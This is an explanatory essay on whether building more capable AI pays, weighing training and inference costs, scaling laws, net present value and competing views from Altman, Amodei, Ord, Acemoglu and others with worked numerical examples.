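# Does Building More Capable AI Pay? Expected Returns, Costs and Investment

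## Why an AI project needs an estimate of what intelligence is worth

The return on more capable artificial intelligence (AI) is the value of an improvement in AI systems minus its cost. A system is more capable if it can reliably complete harder tasks or a wider range of them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time, and the cost of continuing to do so has risen steeply. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimated that the computing for one frontier training run cost about $500 million, and expected the next generation to need between $1 billion and $10 billion. They described the wider spending on AI as "a bet on uncertain returns".

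Deciding whether to build a more capable AI model requires an estimate of both its cost and its payoff. The cost is fairly easy to estimate, since chips, electricity and salaries all have prices. The payoff is harder because it depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much extra value a given increase in problem-solving ability produces, and these returns have no market price. Two people who agree on every cost can still disagree about whether to build the next model because they expect different payoffs.

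### Paying now for income later

To build a model, a developer pays for staff, data and compute (the computing work that goes into training or running a model, and the hardware that supplies it). During training, which takes weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips process an enormous number of examples and adjust the model's internal connections to reduce its mistakes. Inference is running the finished model for users, and that cost recurs with every question they ask. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, made the same distinction in OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), describing training compute as building future capability and inference compute as delivering useful work today. The distinction has become a little less sharp because many recent models give better answers when they use more compute on each one, so a developer can now add some capability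 during inference.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spends heavily on models before it can sell them. In October 2026 it published its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that in the first half of the year Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers. About four-fifths of this spending therefore went towards models that customers could not yet buy. Anthropic had also committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, much of which it owes whether or not anyone uses its models. Its customers had signed for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and many could cut back or leave with little or no notice.

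When costs and income fall years apart, investors compare them using net present value. They add up the expected future income, giving less weight to money that arrives later, and subtract the costs. The project pays if the result is above zero. For example, a household might spend $1,000 on insulation and save $600 on heating in each of the next two years. If it discounts later money by 10% a year, those savings are worth $1,041 today, so the insulation pays. If the same savings arrived in the third and fourth years instead, they would be worth $861 today, which is less than the $1,000 cost.

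AI developers face a harsher version of the household's problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a company could go bankrupt if its growth ran one year behind forecast, or was fivefold a year instead of tenfold (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). A developer that buys compute for two years of tenfold growth has prepared for sales to rise a hundredfold. If sales grow fivefold a year instead, they rise 25-fold, and three-quarters of the new capacity has no paying user. This could happen even if the model is as good as its builders hoped.

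### Three links between money and income

Arguments about AI spending often skip the steps between spending and profit. The spending has to make AI more capable, that capability has to lead to useful work, and the developer has to earn income from that work.

Researchers know most about how spending increases capability, because they have measured scaling laws. These laws relate a model's compute, data and size to its prediction error, which for a language model is roughly how badly it guesses the next piece of text. If each doubling of a typist's practice hours removed a tenth of her mistakes, that would be a scaling law for typing. Bengio and colleagues report that the pattern in AI has held while models grew about a millionfold, with the largest costing hundreds of millions of dollars to train. They add that it is an observed regularity and could break down at larger scales.

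Scaling laws for AI relate inputs to a technical score and contain no term for what anyone would pay for the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-4.5, which improved about as much as scaling laws predicted but which OpenAI discontinued anyway. This is only one case, and weak demand may not have been the reason, since GPT-5 beat it on a range of tests and probably took less compute to train. But a developer who had looked only at the scaling law would have counted GPT-4.5 as a success. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) try to fill this gap with a model of a profit-maximising developer.

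Experiments can measure how far capability turns into useful work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do tasks from their own professions, some unaided and the rest with one of thirteen language models. Using a model raised earnings per minute, including bonuses for good work, by 146%. Improving the model helped much less, with a tenfold increase in training compute cutting the time a task took by 6.3%.

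Economists express a relation like this as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If a bus company raises its fares by 1% and loses 0.3% of its passengers, the elasticity of ridership with respect to fares is −0.3. Merali's figure implies an elasticity of task time with respect to training compute of about −0.03. Even an elasticity this small can have a large effect across a whole economy. Using the measured gains from better models, Merali estimated that continued scaling could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years, provided that running the models stays cheap.

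In the same experiment, the quality of the models' output rose steadily with training compute when they worked alone, but when people worked with them, the quality of the finished product stayed flat from one model generation to the next. Merali attributes this to users stopping once the work is good enough. The finding may well understate what a better model is worth now, because the participants had only a chat window with limited tools and the experiment predates the models of 2026, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Even so, a developer that had measured only the models' solo output would have overestimated the gain to these users.

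A business customer can see the link between capability and work in what it spends. Friar recommends measuring the cost of a successful task, which is everything the customer spends on the work, including staff time for checks and retries, divided by the number of results that meet the standard. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 an attempt and succeeds half the time, a better one costs $5 and succeeds nine times in ten, and checking each attempt takes $10 of an employee's time. A successful task then costs $22 with the cheap model and about $17 with the better one. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells expensive models, and the argument depends on the cost of checking. If checking were free, a successful task would cost $2 with the cheap model and $5.56 with the better one.

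Finally, the company that built the model has to earn money from the model's useful work. If a model saves a law firm $1 million a year, the firm might pay a large part of that sum to the only developer that can offer it, but with three developers competing, it will pay something closer to the cost of running the model and keep the rest. Delay also hurts the developer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. At that rate, a developer has only a short time to charge a high price for a new model. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) found that models no more than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's current revenue.

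Customers can also decide that the work was not worth having. According to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and reported that after they had invested in AI "the value didn't arrive". Companies were still buying despite such doubts, and Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 rose 1,300% to $16.28 billion. But revenue totals don't distinguish customers who are still trying a product out from those who have measured their savings, and spending by the first group is weaker evidence of lasting income.

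The money that the law firm keeps is lost only to the developer. The private return on a model is what its developer earns from it after costs. The social return includes everyone's gains and losses, including those of customers, rivals, workers and bystanders. A beekeeper sells her honey but earns nothing from the apples that her bees pollinate next door, so the honey counts towards both returns and the apples only towards the social one. A model can therefore do a great deal of good while losing its developer money, or do harm while making a profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose.

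### Four models and three guesses about their value

Suppose a developer can build four models, at costs of $0.1 billion, $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. Each model replaces the one before, so a new model pays off only if its worth exceeds the old one's by more than the cost of building it. A model's worth is the present value of all the income, net of running costs, that the developer expects from having it as its best model. The developer knows exactly what each model costs to build but can only guess its worth. The table shows three guesses. Each cell gives the model's worth, followed in brackets by the gain in worth over the previous model minus the cost of building the new one, all in billions of dollars.

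| Model | Cost | Equal gains | Proportional gains | Late jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 (+1.9) | 0.2 (+0.1) | 0.2 (+0.1) |
| 2 | 1 | 4 (+1) | 2 (+0.8) | 0.4 (−0.8) |
| 3 | 10 | 6 (−8) | 20 (+8) | 0.6 (−9.8) |
| 4 | 100 | 8 (−98) | 200 (+80) | 200 (+99.4) |

If every step adds $2 billion in value, the developer should stop after the second model, because the third costs $10 billion. The first two models together cost $1.1 billion and are worth $4 billion, an average return of about $3.60 per dollar, but the third would return only 20 cents per dollar. The decision to build it should depend on this marginal return, the extra value from one more step of spending, rather than the average over all spending.

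If the models are worth $0.2 billion, $2 billion, $20 billion and $200 billion, their worth rises in proportion to their cost (an elasticity of 1), and every step is profitable. The developer should build all four and seek funding for a fifth.

Both cases are compatible with the same scaling law, but they differ in how much each gain in intelligence is worth. Altman wrote that the intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each tenfold increase in spending adds the same amount of intelligence. If C is the cost in billions, I is the base-ten logarithm of C, and V is what the model is worth in billions, then the column of equal gains is V = 4 + 2I. The column of proportional gains is V = 2 × 10^I, which is twice the cost.

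The late jump is the awkward case. The second and third models lose money, and a developer that judged each step separately would stop after the first. Whether it should press on depends on how likely the jump is. Let p be the chance that the fourth model is worth $200 billion, and suppose that otherwise it is worth no more than the third. The last three models together cost $111 billion. They add $0.4 billion for certain and another $199.4 billion with probability p, so they pay only if

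0.4 + 199.4p > 111,

which requires p to be above roughly 55%.

That threshold applies to a developer that must commit to all three models at once and cares only about the average outcome. A company that a $111 billion loss would bankrupt should want better odds. Worse odds may be acceptable if the developer can decide as it goes, because once it has built the third model, it can't recover the earlier spending, and the fourth is worth building if the chance of the jump is just above 50%. Early evidence about the shape of the curve is also worth a lot of money. If the third model revealed for certain whether the jump was coming, the developer could skip the fourth and save $100 billion in the bad case, so a chance of about 11% would justify building the models up to the third.

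Past sales are a poor source of such evidence. Under the late jump, the first three models are worth $0.2 billion, $0.4 billion and $0.6 billion, rising in equal steps as they do under equal gains, but smaller ones. Extending that line gives a forecast of $0.8 billion for the fourth model, which is too low by a factor of 250. An elasticity is not enough either. In both columns the second model costs ten times as much as the first and is worth twice as much, so the elasticity is the same. But the step pays under equal gains, where doubling $2 billion covers the $1 billion cost, and loses money under the late jump, where doubling $0.2 billion does not. Since costs are the same throughout the table, whether a step pays depends on the assumed return curve.

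### Four positions

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that people with rival expectations of AI should write such curves down formally, according to MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013). Few have done so, but most views of current AI spending fall into four groups.

Some people, including Altman, think the value of AI grows faster than its cost, so each larger model more than pays for itself. Others think that returns diminish, and that further gains in capability will soon cost more than they are worth, if they do not already. A third group expects the largest return to come from AI that speeds up AI research, in which case a model's direct sales may be a small part of its value. A fourth view is that competition drives the spending, because a developer that skips a generation of models loses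 customers to rivals even if the new model adds little value overall. A company can hold more than one of these views. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails.

Those who expect fast-growing value and those who expect diminishing returns disagree about how much more users will pay for a better model and how much the next gain in capability will cost. The hope for faster research depends on whether AI can lower that cost. For the competitive view, the main question is how long a better model keeps earning money before rivals match it, and who benefits afterwards. All four views must also account for whether revenue covers spending yet and how large a return investors must expect for current investment to make sense.

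## The case that value grows faster than cost

Sam Altman made the developers' case for spending more on each new model in *Three Observations*, posted in February 2025. He claimed that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources used, that AI prices fall tenfold each year, and that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". From this third claim, he concluded that there was "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

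Under the logarithmic claim, each equal gain in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the one before, so a developer's spending has to grow exponentially for intelligence to rise linearly. That spending is worthwhile only if the gains become more valuable about as fast as they become more expensive, so Altman's argument also depends on his claim about value.

A quantity grows exponentially if each step multiplies it by the same factor, and super-exponentially if the factor itself keeps rising. Let C, I and V again stand for a model's cost, its intelligence (the logarithm of C) and its value. If each unit of intelligence multiplies value by b, then

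V = k × b^I = k × C^(log₁₀ b),

where k sets the starting level. The exponent is the elasticity of value with respect to cost. If b is 2, the elasticity is about 0.3 and costs soon overtake value. If b is 10, it is 1 and value keeps pace with cost, as in the column of proportional gains in the four-model example. Under super-exponential growth b rises without limit, so at some point it passes 10, and from then on every tenfold increase in spending raises value more than tenfold.

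Altman's curve must therefore end up steeper than proportional gains, but it can start out much flatter. Suppose the first model is again worth $0.2 billion, and the next three are worth 3, 9 and 27 times the model before them. The four models are then worth $0.2 billion, $0.6 billion, $5.4 billion and $145.8 billion. At the same costs as before, the second loses $0.6 billion and the third loses $5.2 billion, while the fourth gains about $40 billion. This is a smoother version of the late jump. So even if Altman is right about the shape of the curve, the next model or two may still lose money.

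The claim about falling prices supports the argument less strongly. Altman's example is the price per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word), which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He wrote that lower prices bring much more use. But when a price falls tenfold, revenue grows only if use rises more than tenfold.

Altman gave no measurements to support the claim about value. He described a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days, and then imagined a thousand or a million copies of it. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so a capable one could be worth a great deal, but this doesn't establish whether the next model would be worth ten times more.

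### Amodei's more qualified version

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei proposed estimating "the marginal returns to intelligence" for each task. He compared intelligence to pilots in an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. Extra intelligence is likewise worth little when something else the task needs is in short supply.

Amodei named several such constraints. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so some experiments take months however clever the experimenter is. Particle physicists have too little data to choose between their theories. Even an enormous increase in computing power extends forecasts of chaotic systems only slightly. Laws, habits and governments also slow progress (clinical trials are his main example), and physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can change. He expected many of these constraints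 to loosen over time, since a clever enough system could invent a faster experiment or help design a better particle accelerator.

He gave reasons that others can check for the cases where he thought returns were high. Roughly one major discovery a year, such as a new microscope or a way to edit genes, may drive over half of all progress in biology. He believed that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

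These are reasons to expect faster science, but a developer might collect little of the money from it. They also support a weaker claim than Altman's. In Amodei's account, returns rise in some fields, flatten when another input runs short, and may rise again once someone finds a way around the shortage. He even expected "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence" to limit what AI could gain by improving itself.

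In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity that year, roughly tripling annually, and that each gigawatt cost $10 billion to $15 billion a year. He expected about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029, and put the industry's spending at "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". His figures imply $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in 2028 and $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion in 2029, so 2029 fits better. He also found it hard to imagine that revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030. Even in his slow case, where AI matches a "country of geniuses" only in 2028 and revenue that year is in the low hundreds of billions, revenue reaches trillions by 2030.

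In the same conversation, Amodei used the logarithmic law to argue for restraint. If a company with a $100 billion compute budget raised the share for training from 50% to 70%, it would have only 1.4 times as much training compute, which is about a seventh of the way to a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. He argued that the extra $20 billion might do more good serving customers or paying for better engineers. Patel replied that the return on a genius, even if diminished, could still be quite high. Altman's argument is about how fast the whole budget should grow, while Amodei's is about how to divide it in a given year. But Amodei's reasoning shows that a company can accept the logarithmic law without having to spend as much as possible on its next model.

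### Why returns might rise

The most concrete reason to expect rising returns is that a small improvement in an AI system can change how people organise a whole piece of work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm whose product requires a sequence of steps, each of which a person or an AI system can do. If AI does a chain of consecutive steps, a person has to check only the last one. A longer chain therefore needs no more checking, although it is more likely to contain a mistake.

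One of their examples is a data scientist who fetches data, analyses it and drafts a report. Suppose each step takes an hour by hand, and checking an AI-written report takes an hour and a half, however many of the steps AI did. If the report is wrong, the AI system starts again and the data scientist checks again. Using AI for a single step never saves time, because the check takes longer than the step. If AI does all three steps and succeeds at each with probability q, the expected checking time is 1.5/q³ hours, which is less than the three hours of manual work only if q is above about 79%. Improving the model from 50% to 79% per step therefore saves the data scientist no time, while improving it from 79% to 99% cuts the time almost in half.

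Demirer and colleagues found signs of such chains in data on how people use AI. AI-executed steps cluster together far more than they would by chance, and AI is more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring ones. These patterns support the mechanism but do not measure how much value a better model would add. Once AI does all three steps reliably, the data scientist still spends an hour and a half checking, and improving the model further saves almost no time. As models improve, the value from each workflow barely rises at first, then rises steeply, then levels off, so value can keep accelerating across the economy only if better models keep reaching new and larger workflows.

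The largest jump in value may come when AI can do an entire job. Amodei argued in his essay that while AI does 90% of a job better than a person, the worker who does the remaining 10% becomes more productive and better paid. The employer still has to hire someone. The whole wage becomes money the employer could spend on AI only when AI can do that last 10% as well, and cheaply enough.

Long tasks supply another argument, because they punish small error rates. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the task, it finishes n steps with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to ask how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to s. The answer is

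H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps. But on a task of 100 steps, a model that usually failed will usually succeed. A developer that looked only at short tests would conclude that progress was slowing, even as the length of task its models could finish grew tenfold.

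Real models do not have a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but without room to reason before answering, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, which the researchers confirmed by inserting errors into the record. Larger models lasted longer but still had this problem. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes, and one version of GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in a single turn.

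The paper suggests that continued investment might be worth its cost if the length of tasks a model can complete indicates its economic value. But developers need value to grow faster than cost, which is a stronger condition. Suppose ten times as much compute halves the error rate, so the model can finish tasks about twice as long. If value is proportional to length, a tenfold increase in cost only doubles value. Compounding reliability makes up for flattening test scores, but value outgrows cost only if errors fall very fast with spending or if long tasks are worth far more per step than short ones. It is plausible that long tasks are worth more per step where a model that can finish them no longer needs supervision, as with the data scientist's chain.

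The potential market is also large. Employers worldwide pay workers about $50 trillion a year, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). One per cent of that is $500 billion, or fifty times the cost of a $10 billion training run. Patel cited the same $50 trillion to Amodei as a reason to buy more compute. But the wage bill overstates the market, because competition between developers would keep the price of AI well below the wages it replaced. Super-exponential growth would also soon pass $50 trillion, the most that AI could be worth as a replacement for existing work. After that, AI would also have to create new kinds of value, such as the cures for disease Amodei mentions.

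### GATE, a formal version of the argument

*GATE* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, combines several of these ideas in an economic model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. In the model, investment pays for chips and for research that makes chips and algorithms more efficient. Together these determine the supply of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. Some of it trains more capable systems, which can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and the rest runs copies of those systems as "digital workers". The digital workers produce output alongside people and ordinary capital, and part of that output funds the next round of investment.

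The step from compute to automation is the crucial one. Let T be the effective compute at which AI can do every task, and let C₀ be the lower level at which automation begins to spread. Between those two points, the share of tasks that AI can do is

f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀),

where C is now effective compute, including the boost from extra inference, and f₀ is the share already automated. Below C₀ extra compute automates nothing new. Above it, each tenfold increase adds the same share of tasks, which matches Altman's logarithmic claim if intelligence means the share of tasks a system can do.

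So in GATE, each tenfold increase in compute automates an equal share of tasks, and investment is vast because each share is worth so much. Suppose T is a million times C₀ and nothing is automated yet. Each tenfold increase then automates a sixth of all tasks, which would account for about $8 trillion a year in wages if wages were spread evenly over tasks. A step that cost $1 trillion would pay for itself in under two months, leaving aside running costs and delays in adoption. Very large investment can therefore be worthwhile without super-exponential value, at least until a single step costs many trillions.

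In Potlogea and Ho's default simulation, optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The model's planner spends most of this money before AI produces much, because it knows what AI will produce later. When they made the planner undervalue research and set a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, optimal investment fell only to about 15% of world output. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the forecast capital expenditure of five large American technology companies for 2026 at $755 billion, about a twentieth of that reduced figure.

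Potlogea and Ho suggest that regulation, taxes, the cost of robots or developers capturing little of the benefit could explain this wide gap, but they cannot identify the main cause. They treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also acknowledge that the model may leave out something investors can see, and the result is at least as good a reason to suspect this. They consider the model's default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and in its announcement of *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions.

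Several assumptions push the investment figure up. One, in the default version, is that enough compute eventually automates every task. Others are that software without a body can replace people even in physical work and that data never runs short. The model also has no competing companies or market prices. Instead, an imaginary planner chooses all investment to maximise the present value of everyone's consumption. The $25 trillion is therefore an estimate of what would pay for society, and a developer that had to rely on its own sales revenue could justify far less. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model favourably, pointed out that it also omits social harms such as political instability and the loss of control over weapons. He doubted that AI and human labour would go on complementing each other to a fixed degree, as they do in GATE. However, the model also leaves out any help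 AI might give to other technologies, which would raise the return.

### What "value" and "intelligence" mean

Hao and Merrill object that Altman's claim about value "does not seem well-defined". Calling value "super-exponential in intelligence" has no definite meaning without a scale for intelligence, because the shape of the curve depends on the scale. Suppose value is proportional to the length of task a model can finish. If intelligence means task length, value rises in a straight line. If it means accuracy per step, value rises more and more steeply as accuracy nears 100%. Both descriptions fit the same models and the same sales.

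Altman's best reply is to define intelligence as the logarithm of the resources that go into a model. Intelligence then drops out of the argument, but the logarithmic claim becomes a definition rather than a discovery. The remaining claim is about two sums of money: beyond some point, a 1% increase in spending on a model raises its value by more than 1%. That claim could be false, and it can be tested without a theory of intelligence. A fair test must separate the effect of spending from that of better algorithms, which let the same money buy a more capable model each year.

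The natural measure of value is what customers would pay, and Hao and Merrill use it to bring Altman's claim into their pricing model. Friar, at OpenAI, suggests how a customer could estimate that value. A company picks one workflow, defines what counts as finished, and records how many results were ready to use, how many needed correction and how many a person had to complete. If it repeats this with each new model, it can see whether the value of the work grows faster than the bill. This would make Altman's claim partly testable, one workflow at a time, but it would miss benefits that no customer pays for.

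Those benefits matter because Altman wrote of "socioeconomic" value, which is closer to the social return than the private one. In the same essay he compared AI to the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that people hardly think about the companies that make it. The comparison is worrying for OpenAI's investors because society could gain a lot from AI without much of that value reaching them. Amodei, however, argues that competition among a few developers with distinct models will leave them healthy margins, and that each model can earn back its own cost even while the company makes a loss.

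Whether the spending pays off can depend on how much of a model's value the developer keeps. In the column of proportional gains, each model is worth twice its cost. If customers and rivals took half of that value, every model after the first would lose money, because it would earn the developer only 90 cents more than its predecessor for each dollar spent. On the steeper curve, where value rises by factors of 3, 9 and 27, a developer that kept half would lose about $30 billion on the fourth model. It would have to build a fifth, at a cost of $1 trillion, before the spending paid off.

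## The case that further gains cost more than they bring

Sceptics of larger AI budgets argue that each further gain in capability costs far more than the last, and that even a large gain would add little to economic output. Neither claim is enough alone, since an expensive gain can be worth its price and even a small benefit can justify the spending if it is cheap. Altman accepts the claim about cost, which follows from his logarithmic law, but argues that the gains are valuable enough to justify it.

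### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the claim about cost in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. He started from scaling laws that OpenAI researchers measured in 2020. Many people in AI found their smoothness encouraging, but Ord looked at the slope. If L is the prediction error and C the compute, the law is

L = k × C^(−0.05),

where k is a constant. To halve the error, a developer must multiply its compute by a factor r for which r^0.05 = 2. Raising both sides to the 20th power gives

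r = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

Halving the error takes about a million times the compute, and a tenfold increase cuts it by only 11%. Each halving also takes roughly 2,000 times as much data and a model roughly 8,000 times as large. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord said that developers had already halved the error once by increasing compute. He said that halving it again would take another millionfold increase, and that after that it was probably "game over".

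Ord argued that any single algorithmic improvement reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of error, but not the factor by which compute must grow to reduce error further. If a new method cuts the compute needed for every level of error to a third, halving the error again still takes a million times as much compute. But he also cited an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms improve by this much every year. At that rate, about thirteen years of improvements would halve the error with no extra compute.

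*Scaling AI*, a report from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, shows a similar curve in terms of dollars. It estimates how often AI-written computer programs would pass their tests if developers did nothing except spend more on computing. The last column below is calculated from the report's figures.

| Computing budget | Programs that pass | Cost of each extra percentage point |
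| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | 65% | |
| $100 million | 75% | $9 million |
| $1 billion | 80% | $180 million |
| $1 trillion | 90% | about $100 billion |

These numbers are out of date. They predate today's coding agents, and even when CSET published them, the record pass rates were higher than any in the table because people had found better ways to use existing models. CSET also acknowledged that a small improvement might produce a valuable new ability, in which case spending $100 billion to gain a percentage point could still be worthwhile.

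### Prediction error is not usefulness

Ord's arithmetic is right, but the value of a given cut in prediction error varies. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By his formula, each step reduced the error by only 19%, yet Ord calls the leaps very perceptible. One reason is that some error is unavoidable, since no model can always predict which word a writer will choose next. If 2 units out of an error of 3 are unavoidable, a model that lowers the total to 2.5 has halved the avoidable error, although the total has fallen by only a sixth.

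Ord also accepts that financial returns may grow much faster than technical scores. If they grow more than in proportion to spending, he writes, that would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. His exponent shows how steep the link would have to be. Define accuracy as 1/L, so that it rises as C^0.05. If value rises as the m-th power of accuracy, then

V is proportional to C^(0.05m),

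and value keeps pace with cost only if m is at least 20. A 1% improvement in accuracy would have to make a model about 22% more valuable. That is a lot to ask, though less absurd than it sounds where a small improvement decides whether a long task succeeds at all.

Cost curves like these have also been poor predictors of how fast capability would rise. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath Tier 4, a test made up of research-level mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no earlier model had solved.

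Progress on paid work has been almost as fast. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

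Nobody multiplied their compute by a million in that time. Either small cuts in error were worth a great deal or developers found improvements that the curve leaves out, and probably both are true. Still, these scores show progress per year, which Ord had already granted was impressive. His complaint is about progress per unit of compute, so to answer him fully, a developer would also have to show how much compute each gain took.

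### How much AI could save the whole economy

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won the Nobel prize in 2024, made the best-known case that the benefits are small. A household that spends 2% of its budget on phone calls can save at most 2% when calls become cheaper, however good the new phone company is. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the same reasoning to a whole economy. He used a version of a result called Hulten's theorem:

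productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu needed four figures.

| Input | Figure | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that AI could affect, weighted by wages | 20% | GPT-4's ratings of thousands of job tasks |
| Share of those where AI would pay within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
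| Labour cost saved on each | 27% | Two trials from 2023 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | US industry data |

The first two numbers give the share of tasks affected, 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%. The other two give the average saving, 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%. Their product is a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu then lowered this estimate to under 0.53%, because the trials covered easy tasks and he expected smaller savings on work that depends heavily on context and has no clear measure of success.

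In an economy of about $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the United States, a 0.66% gain is worth about $200 billion a year. The 2026 investment forecasts of the five large technology companies came to $755 billion. Even if the companies collected the whole gain, they would need almost four years of it to recover that one year's spending, though they also sell abroad.

All the inputs except labour's share predate AI agents that can carry out long tasks. The 27% is the average of the results from the two trials. In one, people wrote short documents 40% faster with ChatGPT-3.5, and in the other, call-centre staff worked 14% faster when a program suggested replies. Acemoglu took the 23% from computer vision because he had no equivalent figure for language models, and acknowledged that this was "not an innocuous step".

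Newer inputs would raise the estimate considerably. If AI were profitable on 80% of the exposed tasks and saved 60% of the labour, the same multiplication would give 5.1%. Even if all the labour in the exposed tasks became free, the result would be only 10.7%. The estimate therefore depends most on the 20% figure for exposed tasks, which counts only those that GPT-4 classified as having more than half of their activities within reach of AI and closely related software.

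Other economists have disputed Acemoglu's choices. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reworked his estimate in 2024 and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. Merali's estimate of 20% over ten years is higher still, partly because it allows the models to keep improving, whereas Acemoglu holds the savings at the level of the 2023 tools.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* that Acemoglu still expected a gain of about 0.55% in June 2026, with AI profitably automating around 5% of tasks. Acemoglu said that huge gains would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. The 5% figure now looks low for computer work, given that an agent can complete two-fifths of a varied set of freelance projects. It is easier to defend as a forecast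 of slow adoption.

Acemoglu's calculation leaves out new kinds of work and advances in science, either of which could make the return much larger. It also leaves out profitable but harmful new work, such as making deepfakes and manipulative advertising. He used a study of how much people would pay to be rid of social media to estimate, very speculatively, that AI could appear to raise output by 2% while reducing people's welfare by 0.72%. AI would then have a negative social return despite a positive private one.

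### Setting the bill against the benefit

In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (2024), Bertin Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, projected that training a single model would cost $60 billion by 2030 if past growth in training costs continued, and asked how much productivity growth could pay for such spending.

Martens supposed that digital companies invest $1 trillion in AI and that this makes the other 90% of the economy 3% more productive. Total output would then rise by 2.7%, so the investment would break even in an economy of $37 trillion. If the digital companies collected only half of the gain, the economy would have to be about twice that size to break even, which is nearly the combined $75 trillion output of all the advanced economies. Martens concluded that $1 trillion was a credible limit for AI investment.

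This test compares the whole investment with a single year's gain, so it is fair only if developers lose the income from each improvement within about a year. Otherwise it is too strict. If an improvement lasted ten years and developers kept earning from it, they could break even with about a tenth of the productivity growth, ignoring interest. However, models no more than six months old bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, which suggests that the income may fade within about a year.

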